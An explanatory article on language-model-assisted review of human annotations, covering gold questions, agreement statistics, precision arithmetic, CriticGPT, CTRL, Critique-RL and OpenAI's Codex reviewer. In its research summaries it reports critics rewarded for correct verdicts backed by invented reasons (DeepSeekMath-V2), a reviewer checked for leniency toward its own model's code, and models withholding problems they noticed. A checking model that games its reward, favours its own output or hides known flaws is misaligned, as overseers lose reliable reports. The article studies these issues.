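# Language-model-assisted review of human annotations

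## How human annotations are checked and where a model can help

Language-model-assisted review of human annotations is the use of language models to find mistakes in data that people produce for training and testing AI systems. An annotation is any label, rating, ranking, correction or written answer that a person, called an annotator, makes for that purpose. A reviewer is a person who checks the annotation afterwards. A checking model is a language model that does some of the reviewer's work by looking for faults in the annotation or in the answer that the annotator is judging.

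Annotation is expensive. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Having a second expert redo every annotation would roughly double the cost, which is the commercial reason to try a model instead.

### What annotators produce

The simplest annotation is a choice between answers. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model, annotators write a prompt and choose which of the model's two answers they prefer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes other projects that have collected scores from 1 to 5, or rankings of six or more answers at once. Developers often split such rankings into pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Annotators also write example answers for a system to imitate and,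 on programming tasks, code reviews that list a program's bugs.

A newer kind of annotation is the rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. Six domain experts wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), a project whose tasks included travel planning and academic writing. Each criterion had to be a single assertion that someone could verify independently, with an explicit condition for passing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual way to turn a rubric into a training signal. An evaluator, often another model, scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. A badly written criterion therefore distorts the grade of every answer to that prompt, whereas a careless choice between two answers affects only that pair.

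Developers use choices and rankings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside imitation of written answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result.

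The reward model gives each answer a number, r. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the annotators' choices, and it gives careless choices the same weight as careful ones.

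It is hard to establish how many choices are bad. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but point out that a preference usually has no true label, since two careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that all the annotators' responses are preferences. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that the verdicts depend a good deal on which annotators are kept, though it doesn't show which verdict was right.

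### The older checks

Companies were checking annotators long before language models could help. One method is to mix questions with known answers into the work. In the human evaluation for *DARC* (2026), about one item in ten was an attention check or a gold item, which has a gold label (the answer the researchers treat as correct). The researchers excluded annotators who repeatedly failed, discarded the affected work and reassigned those items to someone else. So roughly a tenth of the effort produced no new data, not counting the rework.

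Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two conditions for a useful check question. Its answer must be certain, and it must look like the ordinary items. They recommend using a few tens of questions, up to a hundred, because annotators can learn to game a smaller set. They also tested two kinds of check question with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Some were realistic comparisons with a clear answer, and others gave an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. For each kind, the researchers compared accuracy on the remaining items between annotators who got every check right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the realistic questions.

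Because this method requires items whose correct answer is certain, it can use only clear-cut ones. A good score therefore shows that an annotator is paying attention and has understood the guidelines, but it gives little information about how well they judge close calls.

A second reviewer can check annotators' work. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes how more experienced and better-paid annotators at Meta, called auditors, grade finished work against a rubric. For example, if helpfulness and truthfulness each carry 30% of the weight and harmlessness 40%, an answer graded 3, 2 and 5 out of 5, respectively, scores 70%. If the score falls below the project's threshold, the item goes back to the annotator with the status "REDO" and stays out of the training data. Human review can be slow. In Longreads (2026), a screenwriter who took this kind of work describes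 waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

Expert review quickly gets expensive when the task is a matter of preference. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model an annotator who judges some fraction of the items carefully and answers the rest at random. On three of the four datasets they studied, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 items per annotator to tell a diligent annotator from a lax one, even on the generous assumption that the expert knows what share of the population prefers each answer. Someone who produces 1,000 annotations a week would need a few hundred inspected every week. A company that could afford that could have the experts do the annotation instead, but it would then have to decide "how to assess the expert".

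Checking annotators against an expert is difficult when even careful people often disagree. Suppose a careful annotator and the expert would each choose the first of two answers with probability 0.6. They then agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while an annotator who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. The expert would need to check a great many such pairs to tell the two annotators apart. If the probability is 0.95 instead, careful people agree about 90% of the time, and a handful of pairs is enough to identify the coin-flipper.

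The third traditional check is agreement between annotators. For *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained raters judged every item, and all three agreed 81% of the time. The researchers also removed raters who kept failing attention checks, and compared the ratings with those of a more experienced team on 210 items, where accuracy averaged 91%. Using three raters means paying for each judgement three times. Requiring them to reach consensus makes the dataset tidier but removes contested cases. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports removing 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output.

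Raw agreement can also mislead, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In one check for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0 because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance. The pairs may well have been fine, but these results can't show whether either annotator would have recognised a bad one. High agreement, even after correcting for chance, also doesn't rule out that everyone misread the guidelines in the same way.

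In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues also propose a cheaper variant for preferences, in which the same person sees the same pair twice. This removes differences of taste between people, and in their comparison it needed fewer inspected items than expert review over a wide range of conditions. The method catches annotators who answer at random, but it misses those who apply the same wrong rule both times.

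### Two different jobs for a checking model

A developer can use a model to check either the answer that a person is rating or the person's own annotation. Discussions of AI-assisted review often conflate the two. CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to describe bugs in code, checks the answer. Models of this type are called critic models, and their written output is called a critique. The critique is meant to help the annotator judge the code, and it may appear before the annotation exists.

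Suppose an annotator prefers program A to program B and writes a sentence explaining why. A critic model might point out that A crashes on an empty list. A model that checks the submission might point out that the explanation describes B, or that the annotator left out a score the guidelines required. Skill at one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at the other. The harm from a mistake also differs, since a false critique can lead a person to change a correct rating, while a false flag on a submission wastes the annotator's time and perhaps loses them the job. The distinction disappears only when the annotation is itself a written answer, because the answer and the submission are then the same text.

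*Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset that links phrases in car adverts to equipment features, is a small example of using a model to check human annotations. The researchers had a language model re-annotate all 5,440 records from 44 annotator identities. They decided in advance to flag an identity only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other annotators. Too few records had a second human label, and the rule flagged nobody. The researchers then removed the two identities that clearly agreed poorly with the model, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23, compared with 0.64 between humans. Manual review of every affected record confirmed that both had misread the task. For instance, one mention of "Alarm" was linked to a power socket and a steering wheel.

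The model's assessment of these two was correct, though they accounted for only 30 records. The researchers had to set aside half of their safeguard to act on the model's output, but the manual review makes the removal convincing.

### Before, during or after the work

A model can help at three points. The earliest is before the annotator starts, when it can provide a draft. Wang and colleagues tested this at Meta on the classification of social media comments. They split 46 annotators into a group that worked unaided and a group that saw a model's confidence scores, with the more likely labels already selected. Across 1,187 jobs, the draft saved an average of 3.17 seconds, or 12%, while accuracy against the auditors' labels barely rose, from 0.963 to 0.965. However, an annotator who has seen the model's answer no longer gives an independent opinion, so later agreement between the two is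 poor evidence that either is right.

The model can instead offer hints while the annotator works. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Uber, which runs a data-labelling business. A language model first breaks the project's guidelines into individual rules. Ordinary code then checks formatting rules such as word counts, a small model checks simple rules such as whether a conversation opens with a greeting, and a larger model judges subjective ones such as professional tone. The annotator gets feedback in about 2.3 seconds and can fix problems before submitting.

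Over a month of production use, annotators accepted 82% of the system's error flags and made corrections, and dismissed the other 18% as false positives. This is encouraging, but it measures only how often annotators accepted the flags, and some may have accepted a mistaken flag because that was quicker than thinking about it. The figure also leaves out errors that the system never flagged. Malreddy and colleagues note that interface changes and ordinary learning may have contributed.

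Finally, the model can flag annotations after they are submitted. Meta's model judge works this way. In *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), the data company Scale AI describes doing the same, with AI agents checking each annotation and human experts handling the edge cases. Because the check comes after submission, it doesn't influence the annotator's judgement, and it can be slower and more thorough. But an annotator who misread the guidelines may repeat the mistake in hundreds of items before a flag arrives.

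### What a flag is worth

Three numbers describe how well any such checker works. Recall is the share of real errors it catches. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. Precision is the one a reviewer notices day to day, and it depends heavily on how common errors are.

Suppose annotators hand in 10,000 submissions and 9% of them are wrong. The checker has 80% recall and a 20% false alarm rate.

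| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong submissions | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Correct submissions | 1,820 | 7,280 | 9,100 |
| Total | 2,540 | 7,460 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,540 flags, 720 are right, so precision is 28%. The other 1,820 land on people who did nothing wrong, and 180 errors escape. Now give the same checker a test set of 10,000 items in which half are errors. It catches 4,000 of the 5,000 errors and wrongly flags 1,000 of the 5,000 correct items, and its precision is 80%. The checker hasn't changed at all. In general, if a fraction b of the items is wrong,

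precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false alarm rate).

Better recall would barely improve precision here. If 9% of the annotations are wrong, a checker that caught every error would still have a precision of only 33% at the same 20% false alarm rate. To reach 80% precision with recall unchanged, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 2%.

Whether 28% is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. A reviewer who reads 2,540 submissions at random will find about 229 errors, while one who reads the 2,540 flagged submissions can find 720, so the checker is useful for deciding what to read. But if it automatically sent back every submission it flagged, it would send back a fifth of all the correct work.

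Uber's system shows the same effect. Malreddy and colleagues tested it on artificial conversations governed by 20 rules, with exactly one planted violation in each, so the conversations obeyed nearly every rule the system checked. On the seven subjective rules, recall was 0.876 but precision was only 0.402, or about 1.3 false flags for every planted subjective violation. Each conversation with such a violation obeyed the other six subjective rules, so a false alarm rate of at most 22% per rule is enough to produce that many false flags. Partly for this reason, Uber shows its flags as suggestions that annotators can ignore.

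Recall is harder to observe than precision because in ordinary production nobody sees the 180 errors that escaped. Developers therefore score checkers against known errors, often ones they inserted on purpose. These test sets can easily contain a far higher share of errors than real work does. The recall and false alarm rate measured on them may carry over to real work if the planted errors resemble the ones people make, but precision must be recalculated for the error rate in the actual data.

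## How OpenAI trained models to point out errors in answers

OpenAI's work on critic models began two years before CriticGPT with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to find flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a story's quiet king turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it should have mentioned the video game.

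Annotators wrote critiques of summaries, and OpenAI fine-tuned a critic model to imitate about 15,000 of them, along with critiques from related tasks. OpenAI also trained the same model to write summaries, revise them in response to a critique, and judge whether a summary has any flaws and whether a critique is valid and helpful.

To test whether the critiques helped people, the researchers asked annotators to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. One annotator reviewed each summary without critiques. Another saw eight model-written critiques of it, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could copy any of them with a click.

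Annotators with the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those working alone and took about as long. On model-written summaries, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for those working alone. They gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, often missing information, but the annotators with critiques also found more serious ones.

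Assisted annotators listed more flaws, and they do not seem to have lowered their standards much to do so. They edited only 15% of the critiques they copied, so they could have been accepting whatever the model suggested. The deliberately misleading summaries help to settle this, because their writers had recorded the flaw they put in. Unassisted annotators found the intended flaw 27% of the time. Assisted annotators found it 45% of the time, so they still missed more than half. Each figure has a margin of about 5 points. The writers also judged whether the critiques were valid, and accepted 73% of those from unassisted annotators and 71% of those from assisted ones.

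The task was also easy. An annotator needed at most about ten minutes to judge a summary, so help could make little difference. Critiques may not help as much, or as safely, on work that the annotator can't really check.

### Judging an answer and explaining what is wrong with it

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different ability. People found the larger models' critiques more helpful. This held even when each model criticised its own summaries, although better models write summaries that are harder to fault. Annotators found nothing wrong with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and more than 30% of the best model's. But even the best critic wrote substantially less helpful critiques than people did.

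A critic might also be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to give a reason that a person could check, which those ratings don't capture. To measure this, the researchers generated two answers to a question and compared two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's yes-or-no prediction that an answer has a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the problem was. This method chose the answer with the less serious problem. If the first method picks better answers, the model's predictions contain information that its critiques leave out.

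On summaries, the yes-or-no prediction picked better answers than critique did, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. Among the artificial tasks, prediction also did better on a logic puzzle, but critique did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) interprets the gap on summaries as a sign that models know about problems they "can't or don't articulate". If so, better training might get models to state those problems. But Saunders and colleagues mention that the model may instead be recognising the writing style of an annotator whose summaries tend to be poor. It would then predict a flaw correctly without having found one, and training could not draw out a critique the model didn't have.

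Newer models, which write out their reasoning before they respond, provide more direct evidence. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle both text and images point out errors in what a user gives them. Across five models, the final response left out 46% of the problems identified in the reasoning, so an annotator who sees only the response would miss them. The models had already put these problems into words, so the explanation based on writing style doesn't apply.

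### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to critique code rather than summaries, using RLHF rather than imitation. CriticGPT reads a programming question and an answer, then writes comments attached to quoted passages of the code. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's path started with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a directory with a similar name would also pass.

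The training went as follows.

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and inserts subtle bugs. For each one, the contractor writes a description, as if they had caught the bug in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times and verifies that it misses each bug at least once.
3. The same contractor rates four critiques of the altered code without being told where they came from. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions.
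4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
5. They train the critic to write critiques that score well with the reward model, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the model in small steps.

A bug can often meet the requirement in the second step even if the critic usually catches it. If a critic has a 50% chance of catching a bug on each attempt, it will miss the bug at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. If the chance is 80%, it will still miss it at least once about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). The researchers also didn't enforce the rule strictly, but they found that it still made the bugs noticeably subtler. They twice replaced the critic that contractors had to fool, so much of the later data was difficult for an early version of CriticGPT.

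Contractors rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up problem. They also rated how concise it was and how good it was compared with the others. The reward model learned from this last rating. Contractors tended to rate their own descriptions of the bugs higher than independent raters did, though they sometimes rated a model's critique above their own. A more experienced reviewer checked some of each contractor's tasks, and the median share checked was 14%.

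This training made CriticGPT much better than an ordinary ChatGPT model at catching planted bugs. The researchers estimated that the ordinary model would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match it, though they call the extrapolation naive. CriticGPT also helped human reviewers write more comprehensive critiques.

### Why the researchers planted bugs

Contractors can't always tell which critique of ordinary ChatGPT code is better, although having them rate such critiques would have been simpler. If one critique says that a program mishandles an obscure feature of a library and another says that its variable names are confusing, a contractor who doesn't know the library can't easily tell whether the first complaint is true. Both critiques may also miss a serious bug that the contractor hasn't noticed either. And much ordinary code has no serious bug, so comparing critiques of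 it would teach the critic little about finding one.

A planted bug is a reference error, meaning one known in advance, so the contractor who inserted it knows at least one thing that a good critique must include. When McAleese and colleagues had two people rate the same critiques, the raters agreed more about whether a critique included the planted bug, and about which critique was better overall, than about whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. On real answers that had received low ratings, which came with no description of a known bug, raters often disagreed about which critique was better overall.

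The researchers then trained critics only on ratings of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted bugs and ChatGPT's naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters made the reward model worse. That is plausible, but the critics may also have done worse because unmodified code contains fewer serious bugs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. GPT-4 did the grading because the results were so poor that the researchers didn't pay for human evaluation.

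A drawback of planting bugs is that people don't make the same mistakes as a language model. The planted bugs were also more severe and harder to find than the natural ones that contractors had caught. CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Without the search procedure described below, it could be less comprehensive on natural bugs than the production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training. But CriticGPT had better precision and recall on natural bugs than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training, so what it learned from planted bugs did partly carry over to natural ones.

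Most of the training code also contained a bug, unlike most of the code an annotator sees, so precision on such code is weak evidence of precision in ordinary work.

### Searching for a better critique

After training, the researchers improved the critiques further with a procedure they call Force Sampling Beam Search. A beam search builds a text in stages and keeps only the most promising versions at each stage. This one works on whole comments:

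1. Insert the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote part of the answer and comment on it. Sample 4 versions.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best 2.
3. Remove the end-of-text marker from both. If the last paragraph contains no quotation, remove that too. Insert the opening marker again, so that the critic has to add another comment, and sample 4 continuations of each.
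4. Keep scoring, selecting and extending until there have been 4 rounds.
5. From the critiques produced in all the rounds, choose the one with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of highlighted passages.

The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the other three rounds extends 2 critiques in 4 ways, producing 8 more. The total is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

The bonus controls how much the search favours long critiques. Suppose a critique with two highlighted passages has a reward score of 1.0, and one with five has a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. The two tie at a bonus of 0.2, because the three extra passages then add 0.6, which equals the gap in reward score.

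A higher bonus therefore improves recall, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug. It also produces more nitpicks and made-up problems. Part of this increase occurs because the contractors recorded whether a critique contained at least one such comment, which is more likely in a longer critique. If every comment had an independent 80% chance of being sound, 36% of critiques with two comments would contain a bad one, compared with 67% of critiques with five. Precision per comment would be the same, but the annotator reading the longer critique would have more false claims to reject.

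McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlighted passages. They used the setting that averaged four for most of their results. A developer can change the setting without retraining the critic, which is convenient because nobody knows which setting is best for RLHF. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect separate annotations and train a separate model for each setting, which the researchers considered too expensive.

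Because the search forces a quotation, it also always produces a critique with at least one complaint. That suits a test set in which every program has a bug. When an annotator is reviewing correct code, a separate step must determine whether to show the critique.

When the researchers applied the same search procedure to ordinary ChatGPT, which hadn't been trained as a critic, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examines a simpler way to find more errors, which is to have a model read the same material several times independently and pool its findings. Additional readings had diminishing returns, though the results didn't establish a limit. The paper reports false alarms alongside each recall figure.

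### Bugs that a classifier missed

McAleese and colleagues also revisited the gap between judging an answer and explaining what is wrong with it. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the planted bugs left no obvious traces. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

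The critics caught many bugs in code that the classifier had labeled, with high confidence, as unaltered. This is surprising if a critique is an incomplete account of what a model can detect, because a classifier only has to give a verdict and so should do at least as well as a critic that also has to describe the bug. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to find out what knowledge a model contains, and left measuring the gap to later work.

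The 54% figure suggests that critics and classifiers make different mistakes, but it doesn't show that critics are better overall. The comparison used the classifier's worst mistakes, so the classifier was bound to do badly, and a critic might do equally badly on its own worst mistakes. A critic can also list several possible bugs and get credit if one of them is real, whereas the classifier gives a single probability. If the two do make different mistakes, using both could catch more bugs than using either alone.

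### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correction

CriticGPT's training depended on people to plant bugs and rate critiques. For code that comes with tests, the tests can replace the ratings. A second model revises the program in response to the critique, and the tests show whether the revision works. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, call their version of this method CTRL.

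Their training has two stages. In the first, a model writes critiques with the help of test results. If a program fails some of its tests, the model sees the exact error message. If it fails all of them, the model receives a hint to recommend starting again. The researchers then train the critic to write the same critiques without seeing the hints. In the second stage, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and the second model makes a revision based on each. A revision gets a reward R of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Each critique then receives the score

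(R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If only one of four critiques leads to a working program, that critique scores about 1.73 and the other three each score about −0.58, so training makes critiques like the successful one more likely. If all four revisions work, or none do, the critic learns nothing from that program.

Xie and colleagues tested CTRL on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, with one revision per program. The figures below are percentages of all programs.

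| Source of the critique | Correct after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No critique or revision | 7.88 | – | – |
| Same model, no critic training | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| CTRL after the first stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL after both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

After the first stage, the critic repaired more programs but also ruined more good ones, and the overall result was no better than with an untrained critic. Almost two-thirds of the improvement from the second stage came from ruining fewer good programs.

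The critic also helped a stronger model, GPT-4o, whose success rate on the same problems rose from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained critic (35.4%) than with CTRL's (33.4%). When CTRL guided revisions by the model it had trained with, more of the resulting programs exceeded the time limit on LiveCodeBench (16.6%, compared with 10.5% without revision), a side effect that the reward did little to discourage.

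CTRL's main weakness for reviewing annotations is that a critique can lead to a correct program without being true. Advice to start again may earn the full reward even if it identifies no bug. That does no harm if the critique goes to another model and the tests decide what happens next. But an annotator needs to know whether the program is wrong and why, and CTRL's second stage doesn't directly reward critiques for getting either right.

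In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this causes trouble even when the reader is a model. They trained critics on maths problems with several rewards that depended on the revised answer. When the reward was only for a correct final answer, the critic became too cautious and left many wrong answers alone. When the reward was five times larger for repairing a wrong answer than for preserving a right one, the critic became too aggressive and spoiled more right answers. In each case, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

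Their remedy was to train judgement first. In the first stage, the critic is rewarded only for correctly saying whether the original answer is right. The second adds a reward for successful revisions but keeps part of the reward for judgement. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained this way judged 85.2% of answers correctly, compared with 71.4% for one trained by CTRL's method. After revision, 58.4% of answers were correct, compared with 53.9% with CTRL's method. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for correct judgement and useful revision, and found that imitation alone didn't produce thorough enough critiques.

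All of this requires a way to check answers automatically. *ExecuCritic* (2026), a more recent method for code, needs an executable test for every training problem, which makes it hard to apply to tasks such as writing documentation. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) extends training through revision to tasks without such tests. It decides how much credit a critique gets by examining the original answer, the critique and the revision together, and it trains the critic and the writer in turn so that the advice still suits the writer's abilities. However, without a test, something still has to judge whether the revision is better, which is the kind of judgement that was difficult in the first place.

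### Automating the planted errors and the ratings

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could learn to plant errors, so that developers wouldn't have to pay people to do it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this for mathematical reasoning in *SPC* (2025). One model, the "sneaky generator", changes a correct step in a solution into a wrong one, and a critic tries to detect the change. The critic gains a point if it succeeds and loses one if it fails, and the generator receives the opposite reward.

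To check that the altered step is wrong, the researchers have another model complete the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They use the pair only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the correct answer and none of those from the altered step do. This leaves out mistakes that a model can recover from, which an annotator might still want to know about.

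Over two rounds of this game, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The game needed no new human labels, but both models had started from a dataset in which people had marked individual steps as right or wrong.

Training a model to match human ratings of answers can also reward false criticisms. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Experts scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. If a proof deserved 0 because its fifth step was wrong, the model could give it 0, blame a correct second step, and still receive the full reward. CriticGPT's raters could more easily notice such a mistake because they knew which bug the critique was supposed to find.

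To solve this, the researchers trained a second model to check the critiques, a step they call meta-verification. Experts rated how accurate and well justified the critiques were, and the second model learned to predict those ratings. The researchers multiplied the first model's reward by the second model's rating, so that the first model was no longer rewarded for a correct score with an invented reason. The average rating of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. These ratings also came from the second model, and the first model had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the increase may not reflect better critiques.

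Shao and colleagues then used the two models to label new proofs. The first model examines each proof many times. If it reports a problem, the second model checks the report several times and confirms or rejects it by majority vote. A proof gets a low score if the second model confirms enough of the reports that gave it that score, and a perfect score if it confirms none of the reported problems. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

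### OpenAI's later code reviewer

OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT is the code reviewer it trained as part of Codex, its programming agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also worked on CriticGPT, says that the earlier research shaped the team's methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT read one short piece of code, while the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, which allowed it to catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

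The team also decided to give up some recall for better precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. A comment is then worth making if its chance of being correct is above about 21%. If catching the problem would save only 4 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct. This is why the team treats many accurate comments about style as harmful.

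Trębacz and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't use the same checker to train a model and to advise people. In training, they would accept more false alarms to catch more errors, and the checker can use extra information about what the task requires. A checker that advises people has to guess what the programmer intended and keep its readers' trust. A critic that assists annotators resembles both, because its false alarms waste a person's time, as in ordinary code review, and any that the person believes also end up in the training data.

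By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This response rate is a more practical test than whether a critic finds a planted bug, but it doesn't measure precision, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

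The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so the team looked for signs that the reviewer was more lenient with code written by Codex. Comments on Codex's code led to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for code written by people. The team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. But these percentages cover only problems the reviewer pointed out, so they would not reflect a bug that the model overlooks both when writing and when reviewing.

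## What CriticGPT changed for human code reviewers

To test whether CriticGPT helps people, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to review code written by ChatGPT, sometimes alone and sometimes with CriticGPT's help. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and their median reported experience with Python was five years. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or wasn't in English. The median review took about 50 minutes.

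When contractors had help, the form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They could also add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often edited them or added new ones. Starting from a pre-filled critique changed their job from finding bugs to mostly deciding which of the suggested bugs were real. People who start from a list may look less hard for what isn't on it. The experiment can't show whether these contractors did, because none of them wrote their own review before seeing the model's.

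Other contractors from the same pool then compared four critiques of the same answer side by side. They didn't know where each critique came from, and nobody rated their own. The critique with the higher overall rating won the comparison, and a tie counted as half a win. The raters also saw a description of the known bug, which made it easier to tell whether a critique had caught it. They had no such help in checking the other comments, so a rater could miss an obscure false complaint, just as the contractor who left it in had.

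### Inserted bugs and bugs that people had already caught

On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think the most important reason is that contractors wrote shorter reviews. They add that contractors often didn't know the particular library involved and that some of the bugs were hard to find. If short reviews are the main reason, some of the gap reflects how much the contractors wrote rather than what they could find. CriticGPT had also trained on bugs inserted in the same way.

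The other test set consisted of bugs that ChatGPT itself had introduced. An annotator had already noticed each one and described it clearly when giving the answer a low rating. CriticGPT's lead was smaller on these bugs, which were easier to find.

| Comparison on bugs that people had already caught | Share won by the first | 69% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
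| Contractor with CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as the usual 95% one. The 95% intervals would be roughly 58–67% for CriticGPT against an unaided contractor and 56–65% for the team, so raters clearly preferred both to the unaided contractor. The difference between the two results is too small to show whether raters preferred the team's reviews or the model's.

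OpenAI announced CriticGPT in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), writing that people with the model's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is how often another contractor preferred the assisted review, not an increase in the number of bugs found.

On both sets, reviews by contractors with CriticGPT were rated much more comprehensive than reviews by contractors alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They included fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's reviews, though more than those of unaided contractors. The thoroughness came mostly from the model, and the contractors contributed mainly by removing bad comments, which fits how they used the form.

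A developer can also reduce bad comments by making the critic's search favour shorter critiques, but the critic then misses more bugs. On bugs that people had already caught, reviews by a contractor and the critic together contained fewer false complaints and nitpicks than equally thorough reviews by the critic alone, at any setting. So the contractors weren't deleting comments at random.

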